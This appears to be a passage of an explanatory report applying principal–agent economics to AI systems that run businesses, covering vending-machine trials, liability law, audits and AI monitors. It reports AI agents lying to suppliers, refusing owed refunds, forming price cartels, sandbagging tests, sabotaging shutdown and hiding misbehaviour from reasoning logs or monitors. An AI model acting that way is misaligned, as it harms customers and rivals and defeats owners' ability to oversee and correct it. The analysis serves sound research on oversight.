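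TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored refunds. Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model. Both accounts could be right, since a model that is honest in most settings may still lie in a contest scored only on money.

### Soltes and Jung's experiments

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study misconduct by AI models running businesses. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* described their working paper in April 2026, while it was under peer review. They tested 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each model ran a simulated vending business for a year, starting with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. Some worked alone, while others shared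 a market with three rivals they could email. The researchers instructed the models to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

The researchers found what the Harvard Gazette calls a "broad pattern" of misconduct, although its account gives no overall rate. Agents refused refunds, claiming that defects were normal variation in the product or citing company policies that did not exist. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke down when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called the move a "declaration of war".

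Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate, citing the agents' reasoning logs, the text a model writes while working out what to do. He compares some of the logs to evidence of a guilty mind in criminal law. Each agent paid a daily fee of $2 plus a charge for the text it processed, so longer reasoning cost more money. In the logs, agents that had at first weighed refund requests carefully began to dismiss most of them, often without reading them properly.

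Soltes compares this to the shortcuts people take. It also resembles the idle manager's behaviour in the worked example. But here the business paid for the agent's thinking, so an agent that reduced this expense was still following its instruction to maximise profit.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines intent more systematically. One AI system picks out claims in the agents' emails, such as those about prices or stock, that can be checked against the simulation's records. Another reads the reasoning before each email to see whether the agent meant to mislead. The check has to allow for timing, because an agent's cash balance changes during the day and an honest figure can soon look false. In one example, Opus 4.6 considers price alignment in its reasoning and then proposes it to a rival running on Gemini 3 Pro. The agents in both projects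 traded on Bay Street, so the two may draw on some of the same simulations and should not count as fully independent evidence.

The Harvard Gazette mentions no comparison group of agents told to obey the law. Such a group would show whether an owner could prevent most of this misconduct by adding a sentence to the instructions.

### Skyfall AI's acquired businesses

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, buys existing companies and puts an AI system in charge. In July 2026 it planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double the business's revenue within six months. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties such as banking and taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

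By 9 November, Skyfall AI had three small digital businesses running on Steve-001, a network of AI agents. The owner's role was larger than the July plan suggested. A person sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, and a rule-checking program decides whether to allow each action, block it or require approval. In Skyfall's example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and review anything larger. The company nevertheless advertises a $2 million programme to buy five more start-ups and run them "100% autonomously".

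The results come from Skyfall itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 per cent, while another's was 3 per cent below its level at purchase. The third business had been on the system for only a week. Skyfall also presents the second business as a success, because its revenue had been falling for five years and has stabilised.

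The 127.7 per cent revenue growth calls for caution. The figure is given without an amount, and growth from $1,000 to $2,277 a month would produce it. Skyfall AI says the growth took place over the last quarter but that the business had been on Steve for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve. Higher revenue may also have required more spending on advertising and computing. Most importantly, there was no similar business under a human manager for comparison, and a new owner with money to spend might have increased sales without Steve.

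During a website update, two of Steve's agents, one for growth and one for engineering, kept handing the same task back to each other, as sometimes happens in human offices. One of them lacked the access needed to do it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

### Sorting the failures

| Failure | Where it happened | Most likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes sold below cost, made-up payment account, claims to be human | Project Vend | Incompetence |
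| Illegal onion contract, wage below the minimum, belief in false claims | Project Vend | Incompetence |
| Business closed after a mistake about deliveries | Vending-Bench | Incompetence |
| Eggs without a stove, canned tomatoes | Stockholm café | Incompetence |
| Task passed back and forth | Steve-001 | Incompetence |
| Refused refunds, lies to suppliers, cartels, broken agreements | Vending-Bench 2, Soltes and Jung | Badly stated goal |
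| Emails in employees' names | Stockholm café | Unclear, perhaps a badly stated goal |
| Repeated discounts and giveaways | Project Vend | Unclear, incompetence or an unwanted goal |
| All-night conversations | Project Vend | Unclear, probably incompetence |

None of these cases clearly involves an unwanted goal. The agents were instructed to increase their bank balance, and they fixed prices to do so. A respectable owner would object to the method, but the agents were still pursuing the goal they had been given. They may well have known that cartels are illegal, which would make their conduct worse but would not change their goal. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies was also a way to make money, although it looks like a desire for power.

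The giveaways come closest to showing an AI system pursuing an objective of its own. They cost the shop money, always favoured the customer, and resumed after Claudius had agreed to stop. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. When discounts fell under Seymour, refunds and store credits rose, which is consistent with the systems trying to please customers and finding another way to do it. But there are more ordinary explanations, since Claudius had trouble remembering earlier decisions, Seymour was a new decision-maker, and better instructions reduced the problem. An experiment that blocked one kind of generosity at a time, with the same model and customers, might show which explanation is right.

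The two systems' all-night conversations used computing capacity without benefiting the shop, which resembles diverting a firm's resources. But stronger instructions eventually stopped the conversations, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that either system tried to protect them.

Newer models are better at running businesses. In simulations, a model in early 2025 could persuade itself to close its business within weeks, while by July 2026 the best model was turning $500 into more than $11,000. The evidence from real businesses is weaker, because Project Vend's tools improved along with its models and Mona was still buying unusable food in 2026.

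Failures from badly stated goals show no such decline. They became less common with Opus 4.8 and returned with Fable 5 and Opus 5. OpenAI's models reportedly used clean tactics in April but broke a price agreement in July. More competent models may even be more prone to these failures, since a model has to run a business fairly well before it can organise a cartel. There is no clear case of unwanted goals to start from, so there is no trend to measure. The apparent eagerness to please, at least, has not carried over to the simulations, where newer models often refuse to pay customers money they are owed.

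### From a vending machine to a large firm

These trials showed no clear unwanted goal, but that is weak evidence about large firms because the systems had little opportunity to pursue one. A vending machine has no computing capacity worth diverting, unlike the firm in Pinter's model, and a system with $500 and a stock of snacks can do little except trade. A manager with thousands of processors and a research budget would have many more options.

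The people running the trials could also see much more than most owners can. They could read an agent's messages and reasoning afterwards, and in a simulation they knew the true price of everything. Shareholders in a large company see quarterly accounts and whatever management chooses to report.

Almost none of the evidence involves employees. Mona's baristas noticed the eggs because they had to store them, and they felt free to mock their manager in front of customers. Staff whose pay and promotion depend on an AI manager might keep quiet, and warehouse workers might not learn that it had emailed a regulator in their name. A few months in one café cannot show how an AI manager would handle a pay dispute, or whether good employees would stay.

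A large firm might catch many of Claudius's mistakes before they reached a customer, because its lawyers would probably stop an illegal onion contract and its accountants would notice goods selling below cost. Those departments would have more trouble with a manager that understood their checks and had a reason to get around them, but none of the trials tested that situation.

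## Pay, penalties and legal liability

The bonus of 25 in the worked example works only if the manager wants money. If an AI manager has no use for money, the owner must offer something else it values or change what it values.

### What could replace the bonus

Computing capacity is the closest substitute for money, because an AI system cannot run without it and can do more when it has more. However, the owner will find it hard to know how much to offer. Suppose the owner promises computing time that costs 25, but the manager values it at half that, or 12.5. Working raises the chance of receiving it by 0.4, so the manager expects to gain only 5. The burden of effort is still equivalent to 10, so the manager stays idle. The owner should also know what the manager would do with the extra capacity, since the manager could use some of it to get around the owner's checks.

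The owner could instead threaten to shut down a manager that fails. In the example, this works if staying in operation is worth at least 25 to the manager. It saves the cost of a bonus, but even a hard-working manager fails two times in ten, and the owner would have to carry out the threat then too. The owner must also know what the manager counts as being shut down. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, discusses shutdown tests of OpenAI's model o3 in which Palisade Research found sabotage in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down, rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that no other copy of them existed.

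Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models (the numbers that training produces), partly because of the risk that models will act to avoid being shut down. As Arbel and colleagues point out, the promise can reassure a system only if those weights are what it wants to preserve. The threat of shutdown may also give an AI manager that values staying in operation a reason to hide its failures.

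The owner could also reward the manager by letting it spend some time on tasks of its own choosing. The owner would need to know that the tasks are harmless and that the manager will keep to the agreed limit. The reward is also worth little to a manager that can already divert capacity unnoticed.

Changing the reward in training works differently, because it alters the manager's objectives. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) takes this approach, treating the language model as the agent and the choice of reward as the principal's problem. The owner pays no wage but must be able to score the conduct it wants.

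There is little evidence on how AI managers would respond to any of these offers. Arbel and colleagues argue that a system capable of pursuing goals must adapt to costs, and they built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models react to changing legal penalties. A model that responds to a penalty in its instructions might still ignore a penalty it expected to escape.

### When the owner knows neither the aims nor the abilities

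*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies what an owner can achieve without knowing an AI system's goals or abilities. In the paper's model, the system first makes a "report", which can be any behaviour that affects how the owner later treats it, such as its performance on a test. The system then receives rewards or permissions that depend on the report, and acts. A capable system can hide its ability by failing a test on purpose (sandbagging), but a weak system cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

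A permission is a kind of reward in this model, because forbidding an action amounts to making its reward infinitely bad. Take a spending cap. Suppose the right amount to spend on a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the manager can see what it is. The manager always wants to spend b more than that, where b is at most 50. If the owner's loss is the square of the spending error, the best cap is

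100 − b.

For a bias of 20, the best cap is 80. It limits overspending on large projects but underfunds the very largest. The cap reduces the owner's average loss by 27 per cent. At a bias of 50, the manager's knowledge is worth nothing to the owner, who does just as well by giving every project a budget of 50.

Now suppose the owner has one of two managers, with equal probability. The weaker one can spend up to 90 and has a bias of 10. The stronger one can spend up to 100 and has a bias of 30. An owner who could tell them apart would cap the weaker manager at 90 and the stronger one at 70. But if the caps depend on a test, the stronger manager will deliberately fail it to get the looser cap. The owner's best choice is a single cap of about 78, so the test achieves nothing.

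If the stronger manager has the smaller bias, testing works perfectly. The stronger manager should get the looser cap, and it can prove its strength by passing a test that the weaker one cannot. The value of a capability test therefore depends on whether stronger systems have larger or smaller biases, which an owner usually won't know about the systems on offer.

The single cap comes from a more general formula:

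100 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias).

In the example, the average bias is 20 and the variance is 100, so the owner allows 77.6. If the owner knew the bias was exactly 20, they would allow 80, so uncertainty slightly reduces the manager's freedom. Bergemann and colleagues find that learning more about a system's bias is more valuable when the average bias is small, because the owner then gives the system more discretion.

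They also consider using several AI systems to discipline one another. A human's bonus comes out of profit, but a training reward is only a number, and the owner can make it as large as necessary. Suppose two AI managers examine a project that is sound half the time. If it is sound, both see good signs. If it is not, only one of them does, and each is equally likely to be that one. Both want to invest regardless. The owner scores each manager's report against the other's:

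| Manager's report | Other reports good signs | Other reports bad signs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good signs | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bad signs | 1 | −1 |

A manager that saw bad signs knows that the other saw good ones. If the other is honest, honesty earns it 1 and lying earns 7/9. A manager that saw good signs believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too, so honesty earns an average of 5/9 and lying earns 1/3. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The owner can multiply all the scores by a number large enough that this advantage outweighs the managers' wish to invest. The owner can then permit investment only when both report good signs.

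This scheme requires the owner to know what each manager would believe about the other. The proof shows that honesty is one stable outcome but does not rule out others. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion for later work, and two copies of the same model might easily coordinate their reports.

Opposing biases can also help the owner. If one manager overspends when another underspends, and the owner knows exactly how their biases are related, the owner can infer both biases from the gap between their spending. Rewards based on that gap can then bring both managers' spending close to the right amount.

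The owner might also put a weaker AI system in charge of the manager. In the model, this monitor can detect the manager's bias but cannot see the right amount to spend, and it has a bias of its own. Suppose the monitor's bias is 10, and the manager's is 30 with probability p and otherwise zero. According to the paper's formulas, the owner's best choice changes with p:

- When p is below about 9 per cent, the monitor should only decide whether to let the manager act or impose a fixed budget.
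- Between about 9 and 12 per cent, it should set spending limits.
- Above about 12 per cent, it should design the manager's rewards.

A monitor with more power corrects more of the manager's bias but also imposes more of its own. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of rewards that avoids this trade-off. The monitor, whatever its bias, picks a reward from the menu that makes the manager do exactly what the owner wants. The result requires the monitor to know the manager's bias precisely. The paper is preliminary and its examples are deliberately simple, so they are more useful for showing what an owner needs to know than for setting an actual cap.

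### Rewarding profit at the expense of safety

An owner can base rewards only on what the owner can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that this limit can be a reason to reward even measurable work less strongly.

Suppose a warehouse manager divides the day between raising profit, which the owner can measure, and improving staff safety, which the owner cannot. Spending x hours on either task is worth 24x − x² to the owner. On a flat wage, the manager willingly works eight hours and splits them equally, as the owner asks. With a profit bonus, the manager works twelve hours, all on profit.

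| Pay | Hours on profit | Hours on safety | Value of profit work | Value of safety work | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat wage | 4 | 4 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Profit bonus | 12 | 0 | 144 | 0 | 144 |

The bonus makes the manager work longer and raises measured profit by 80 per cent, but it leaves the owner worse off. The owner would see only the higher profit in the accounts until someone was hurt.

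This result comes from limited time, and an AI manager can often get more time by running more copies of itself. More copies would not solve the problem in the warehouse, where guard rails cost money and slower conveyor belts reduce output. A manager rewarded for profit has a reason to cut the guard rails and speed up the belts even if it has unlimited attention.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy, a flat wage, may suit an AI manager better than a human one. It gives a human little reason to do more than they would anyway, whereas an AI manager that does not dislike effort may not need a bonus. The owner would then rely on the manager to look after safety without a reward, which is reasonable only if its training has made it do so. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For example, a firm could make a separate AI system responsible for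 safety, with nothing to gain from profit and the authority to stop work.

### Would the losses stay small?

Standard agency models usually predict modest rents. Robin Hanson took this as evidence against stories in which delegating to AI ends in catastrophe.

Carlier and Davidson asked whether the models really conflict with those stories. In one story, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AI systems gradually gain influence while pursuing goals that only resemble what people want. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario does not require unusually large rents. The harm comes later, when the systems use what they have accumulated. They compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her earnings and shoots her employer, since an agency model includes the earnings but not the shooting.

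The other case is an accident in which the AI does something its owner never imagined. Suppose the manager in the worked example can also falsify a safety certificate. This takes no effort and guarantees apparent success, but later costs the owner 1,000. Under the bonus of 25, honest work leaves the manager with 10 after effort, while falsifying the certificate earns it 25. The owner's loss is forty times the manager's bonus. A model with only two actions, working and idling, cannot predict this loss.

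One commenter replied that real owners are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that existing models still explain real agency problems well. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that models of unawareness offer little insight, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The commenter answered that simple models, such as supply and demand, can be useful. But a model that leaves out the false certificate can't be used to calculate its likelihood.

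Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, questioned the models' assumption that courts will enforce contracts, because institutions might be unable to enforce them against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson, crediting Ben Garfinkel, replied that people would notice and stop using such systems. This is a good answer for failures that appear early and can be reversed. Another reader argued that the real contract is the AI's own motivation, which no court has to enforce. That would help only if the owner had got the motivation right, in which case there would be little need for a contract.

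The worked example suggests that competition removes the manager's rent only if the manager has something to put at stake. Even with a thousand rivals for the job, the bonus could not fall below 25, because whoever took the job for less would not work. Rivals could compete by paying the owner up to 10 in advance for the position, but an AI system that owns nothing cannot do that. The example therefore counts against one reader's argument that rivals should accept lower and lower pay until no rent remained, and that any surviving rent must come from a lack of competition.

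### Giving an AI manager something to lose

The law cannot fine or imprison an AI manager as it can a human one, because the AI has no money or liberty to lose. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work for AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which operate at unprecedented speed and scale. In his example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000, without saying which methods are forbidden, when the agent should ask for consent or whether it may delegate to other agents. Kolt wants new technical and legal systems that make AI agents more visible and settle who is liable for them.

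Arbel and colleagues think that holding humans liable will not be enough. They argue that if an employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be odd for the law to punish only the employer, because the employee knew the plan and could most easily have stopped it. They think the same reasoning applies to an AI system whose owner took reasonable care.

One proposal would create a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The owner would give a managing AI a secure digital key, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other systems, such as for purchases of up to $100. The law would treat every action signed with those credentials as the company's, even if a subordinate system had misused its permission. A public registry would identify the human owners.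 Eventually, AI systems taking significant actions in public would have to operate through such companies.

If an A-corp harmed someone, a court could take its assets. Without money, it could not buy the computing capacity its manager needs to run. In principle, this loss is the penalty for failure that would have removed the rent in the worked example.

The penalty must also reach the right system. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. With an A-corp, no one has to identify which of many copies did wrong, because all of them depend on the same assets. Its manager would have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and companies that shared it carelessly would run out of money. This prediction comes from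 an analogy with human firms and is untested.

The threat of losing company assets works only if the manager cares about those assets. A loyal manager cares about them because its owner does. A manager with a private objective cares about them to the extent that it expects to use them for that objective. The law can therefore influence a disloyal manager by threatening the resources the manager hopes to divert. An A-corp may give such a manager a reason to obey the law without giving it any new reason to obey its owner.

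A common objection to A-corps is that they could protect the humans behind them from liability. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested. Suppose an A-corp has assets of 50, and skipping a safety check saves 20 but creates a 5 per cent chance of harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 50, so a company that could pay in full would do the check. The A-corp can lose only 50, so its expected penalty is 2.5 and it gains by skipping the check. It would need assets of at least 400 for the penalty to deter it.

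In reply, Arbel and colleagues point to existing exceptions. Courts can make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. Owners also remain responsible for wrongdoing they direct. Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability if experience showed a need. These exceptions depend on litigation after the harm, when the money may be gone. Requiring enough capital or insurance in advance would deal with the example more directly.

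The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI systems will act in the economy anyway, and that registered companies make their owners easier to trace. Their reply is stronger if registration is compulsory, since people with something to hide would otherwise not register.

### Who answers today

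No AI system can currently own property or be sued in its own name in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for some robots, but no EU law has created that status. When an AI manager breaks a contract or injures someone, the claim is usually against the firm that used it.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, supports this approach by describing computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind courts in the three jurisdictions considered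 here, but it suggests how they may respond to a firm that blames its AI manager.

Directors can be personally liable for failing in their duties, while shareholders can usually lose no more than their investment. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors can be liable for a bad-faith failure to oversee the business. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. Directors who approve whatever an AI manager proposes give up what Aghion and Tirole call real authority but keep their legal duties.

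The developer may be liable too. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows individuals to claim for injury and certain other losses from a defective product without proving negligence. It does not cover a firm's lost profit, so an owner whose AI manager diverted resources would need another basis for a claim, probably its contract with the developer.

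Criminal law is less certain, because many serious offences require intent or knowledge. An American company can be guilty of a crime through an employee who acted for its benefit, but an AI manager is not an employee. A 2023 UK law made companies liable for economic crimes by their senior managers, but it defines a senior manager as an individual. If an AI manager formed a cartel, as some models did in simulations, and no human knew, prosecutors might struggle to find anyone with the required intent or knowledge. Civil penalties would be easier to impose in the EU, where the European Commission can fine firms that break competition law negligently. A firm also has less room to blame its AI for offences that require no intent, which include many pollution offences.

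### Can an AI be a director?

An AI system cannot be a company director under the main rules in the United States or the United Kingdom. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, as does the Model Business Corporation Act, on which many other states base their laws. In the UK, every company must have at least one human director. The Companies Act has allowed another company to serve alongside that person, though Parliament legislated in 2015 to restrict this. An AI system is neither a human nor a company, so it cannot fill either role.

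The EU has no single rule on who may sit on a company's board, because this is mainly a matter for national law. Germany requires the managing directors of its main types of company to be human. France allows one company to sit on the board of another if the second is a *société anonyme*, the standard French form of public company, but the company on the board must appoint a human to represent it. The *Societas Europaea*, the EU's own form of public company, has a similar requirement where it permits corporate board members. None of these rules allows an AI system to serve as a director or as a company's representative on a board.

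American law may offer a way around the restriction. Limited liability companies do not need a board, and the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that their governing agreements can already commit them to follow software's decisions. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise certain organisations governed through algorithms. These arrangements give legal effect to a program's decisions without making the program a director or a legal person.

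A simpler option for most firms is to keep human directors and let the AI manager make the decisions. Skyfall AI's original plan came close to this. The law lets directors delegate a great deal, but they remain responsible for supervising the AI manager's work, even when it acts faster than they can read its reports.

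## What owners can observe and verify

A penalty deters an AI manager only if the owner is likely enough to find out what it did. In practice owners have incomplete monitoring, meaning they observe only some of the manager's actions or measure them with error. Checking also takes time, and some people check more carefully than others.

### How often an owner must check

Suppose a forbidden act is worth g to the manager, which keeps that gain even if the owner finds out. Detection costs the manager L. If the owner detects the act with probability p, the manager gains nothing from it on average when

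pL ≥ g.

If the manager gains g = 2 from an act and loses L = 10 when caught, the probability of detection p must be at least 0.2 to deter it. With L = 1, no amount of checking is enough, because the manager would lose only 1 for an act worth 2 even if detection were certain.

The owner must also allow for audits that miss violations. If an auditor who examines a forbidden act recognises it only half the time, the owner must audit 40 per cent of decisions to reach p = 0.2. For an AI manager that makes 1,000 decisions an hour, that means 400 audits an hour. At six minutes each, these would require 40 auditors working at once.

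For an AI manager, the penalty for being caught, L, might be a loss of computing capacity or a shutdown, and the owner may misjudge how much the manager wants to avoid either. Suppose the manager gains 2 from misconduct, and the owner believes L is 10 when it is really 4. The detection probability p needed to deter the misconduct is then 0.5, not 0.2. Audits that fail to deter misconduct can still be worthwhile, because they let the owner repair the damage or retrain the manager before it acts again.

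An owner can monitor each AI manager less closely when the firm runs many copies of it. Suppose 100 copies share one policy, meaning the same rule for choosing what to do. If the rule favours the forbidden act, all 100 commit it, so catching one reveals the conduct of the rest. The owner can then withdraw every copy, and each loses 10. If the chances of catching each copy are independent, a chance of about 1 in 450 per copy gives the owner a 20 per cent chance of catching at least one, whereas a single manager would have to face a 1 in 5 chance of being caught.

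This similarity can also work against the owner. An auditor who doesn't recognise a trick in one copy's work will probably miss it in the others, so 100 audits may be little better than one. The copies also do their damage at the same time, and withdrawing them all could leave the firm with no managers. Good conduct by one copy doesn't show that the others are behaving well, because they may be working from different information. Models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary work, so good conduct under audit may not continue when nobody is checking.

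### Which records are worth using

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) sets out which information should affect a manager's pay. Under its informativeness principle, a new signal is worth using if it adds information about the manager's action beyond what the owner already has. The signal is worthless if, for any given result, its probability distribution is the same whatever the manager does.

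In the earlier worked example, effort raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and the bonus of 25 left the manager with a rent of 10. Now add a log of the manager's work. Suppose the log is clean 90 per cent of the time if the manager makes an effort and 30 per cent of the time if not, whether or not the project succeeds. The owner pays the bonus b only if the project succeeds and the log is clean. A working manager collects it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and an idle one with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Working is at least as attractive when

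0.72b − 10 ≥ 0.12b, which gives b ≥ 16.7.

Expected pay is now 12, so the rent falls from 10 to 2 and the owner keeps 68 instead of 60.

If the manager learns to produce a clean log without doing the work, the log will be clean 90 per cent of the time whether or not the work is done. The bonus then has to rise to 27.8, expected pay returns to 20, and the log saves the owner nothing. If the manager disliked risk, using the log would leave the owner worse off, because pay would depend on one more thing that the manager's effort did not affect.

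Signals that a manager can't influence, such as sales at other shops, can still help an owner judge the manager's work. If every shop in the city had a bad month, a fall in one shop's sales is weaker evidence about its manager. But this comparison can fail when copies of the same AI system manage all the shops. If every copy diverts the same share of its computing capacity to its own objectives, the shops' results fall together, and the owner may blame the market.

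AI managers can produce far more records than human managers, but most of these records cover only part of what the owner wants to know. A payment record shows where the money went. A meter shows how much computing capacity a task used, but not whether the task served the firm. The reasoning that a model writes before it acts can help the owner judge its motive only as long as it reflects the real cause of the decision, and a model can write a plausible explanation that played no part in its choice.

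Holmström's principle assumes a fixed relationship between a manager's actions and the signals an owner observes. But using a signal to reward or punish the manager can make that signal unreliable. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, for example, models learned to keep misbehaviour out of their written reasoning. An owner may therefore do better to exclude some records from the reward scheme and use them only for investigations.

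The owner can also test a stated reason by running the decision again. Suppose the AI manager says it chose a supplier for its fast delivery. The owner can restore the manager to its earlier state, change the data to show slow delivery from that supplier, and see whether the choice changes. If the manager still picks that supplier, delivery was probably not the deciding reason. This test is much harder to run on people, because a human manager would remember the first decision.

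### When checking becomes the bottleneck

All of this takes somebody's time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the shortage of people able to check AI work will limit economic growth. They arrange all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate at the end, and give each task i two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t(i) / S

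K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to AI systems, w is the wage, and S is the experience of the people who check. The time t(i) is how long it takes before the results of a task show whether the work was good, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Long delays are expensive even if the checking takes an hour, because the checker remains answerable until the result is known.

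Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than w. People can afford to check the task when checking it costs less than a verification budget, B. Suppose that w = 1, B = 2 and the time needed to judge task i is t(i) = 10i, so that the tasks hardest to automate also take longest to judge.

| Situation | K | S | Tasks worth automating | Tasks people can afford to check | Automated but too costly to check |
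|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| More computing power | 0.9 | 2 | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Less experienced checkers | 0.9 | 1.5 | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to decline because people acquire it by doing the work that AI takes over. In the simplest version of their model, S settles at the total time people spend on such work and on simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If work takes 0.3 of people's time, practice takes 0.1 and the rate is 0.2, S is 2. When automation cuts work to 0.2, S falls to 1.5, as in the last row. They cite a 2025 finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers. That finding is consistent with a future shortage of experts, but it measures employment,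 not the ability to check AI's work. Experienced people also speed up their own replacement, because their corrections become training data.

The difference between the share of tasks worth automating and the share people can afford to check is what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap. A wider gap makes AI systems drift from what people want, while human oversight pulls them back. In the long run alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, settles at

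T / (T + η × gap),

where T is the share of time people spend on oversight and η is the strength of the drift. With T = 0.5 and η = 1, alignment in the three rows of the table would be 0.83, 0.5 and 0.45.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, only verified AI work adds to the economy's productive labour. Unverified work by misaligned systems uses up resources while appearing useful, so measured output can grow even as less of it is worth having. They predict that pay for easily measured work will fall towards the cost of computing, however much training the work used to require, and that income will move to people and firms that can check results and insure against failure. Expert checking may also become more expensive. If doubling a checker's experience triples the wage, each check costs 50 per cent more. They expect most decisions with distant consequences, including corporate strategy,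 to be too expensive to check. An owner would most want to check these decisions in an AI manager's work.

They propose widening the range of affordable checks by making firms liable for failures (which raises B), paying for simulated practice (which raises S) and keeping better records (which shortens t). Their suggestions include tamper-evident logs that record which model acted, what data it used and who gave permission. Such a log would stop a manager from altering it later, though it could still contain a false explanation.

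The model is not backed by estimates, and its main conclusion follows closely from its assumptions. It assumes that computing power can grow without limit and human experience cannot, so the gap has to widen unless something else changes. The gap is also a poor measure of danger in some cases, as Catalini and colleagues partly acknowledge. If AI can do half of all tasks and people can check only the other half, the gap is zero and the equation would predict no drift, even though nobody is checking any of the AI's work.

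The limit on growth depends on the stronger assumption that unverified work adds nothing even when the AI is perfectly aligned, but a correct refund helps the customer even if nobody reviews it. The model also leaves out deterrence. Under the audit condition, checking a fifth of decisions can deter the manager from acting against the owners in the rest, provided the manager has enough to lose. Checking may well slow growth, but the limit is probably looser than in the model.

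### Can AI check AI?

Firms short of human checkers can use AI systems instead, which get cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do this and regret it. In their model, a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks makes more work look verified while alignment gets worse. They represent this by multiplying the drift by a "correlation penalty" much larger than one, which they assume rather than measure.

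A calculation shows when shared blind spots matter. Suppose an AI manager makes 100 bad decisions. Each AI checker misses every bad decision that comes from a blind spot it shares with the manager and, independently of the other checkers, 10 per cent of the rest. The table shows how many bad decisions get past all the checkers.

| Bad decisions due to a shared blind spot | One checker | Two checkers | Three checkers |
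|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 19 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 55 | 50.5 | 50.1 |

Adding checkers soon removes nearly all the errors, unless the checkers share a blind spot. In that case, the errors that none of them can see remain, however many checkers are added.

Even in the bottom row, a single checker catches 45 bad decisions, so adding one helps if the owner changes nothing else. But using it to replace a person who would have caught 60 does harm. An owner who had tested the checker only on ordinary errors would have measured a 90 per cent success rate and might well make that replacement.

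Two copies of the same model are likely to share the most blind spots, as Anthropic suspected of Claudius and its AI boss. A checker from another developer may share fewer, though developers train their models on much of the same text. The owner can test this by comparing the checker's verdicts with later outcomes, such as complaints about orders it approved. This works within weeks for a shop's orders but could take years for a decision to enter a new market.

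AI checking is more reliable when the checker can apply a rule that does not depend on its own judgment. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can confirm are correct without knowing how the AI found them. In a firm, a simple program can match payments against deliveries, and a persuasive email will not change the result. But rules cover only what somebody thought to measure, so software can pass every test and still contain a security flaw.

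A checker may also approve bad decisions on purpose if it has the same private objective as the manager. A more capable checker would not solve that problem, and adding AI supervisors above it would only give the owner more systems to watch.

### How people check an AI "employee"

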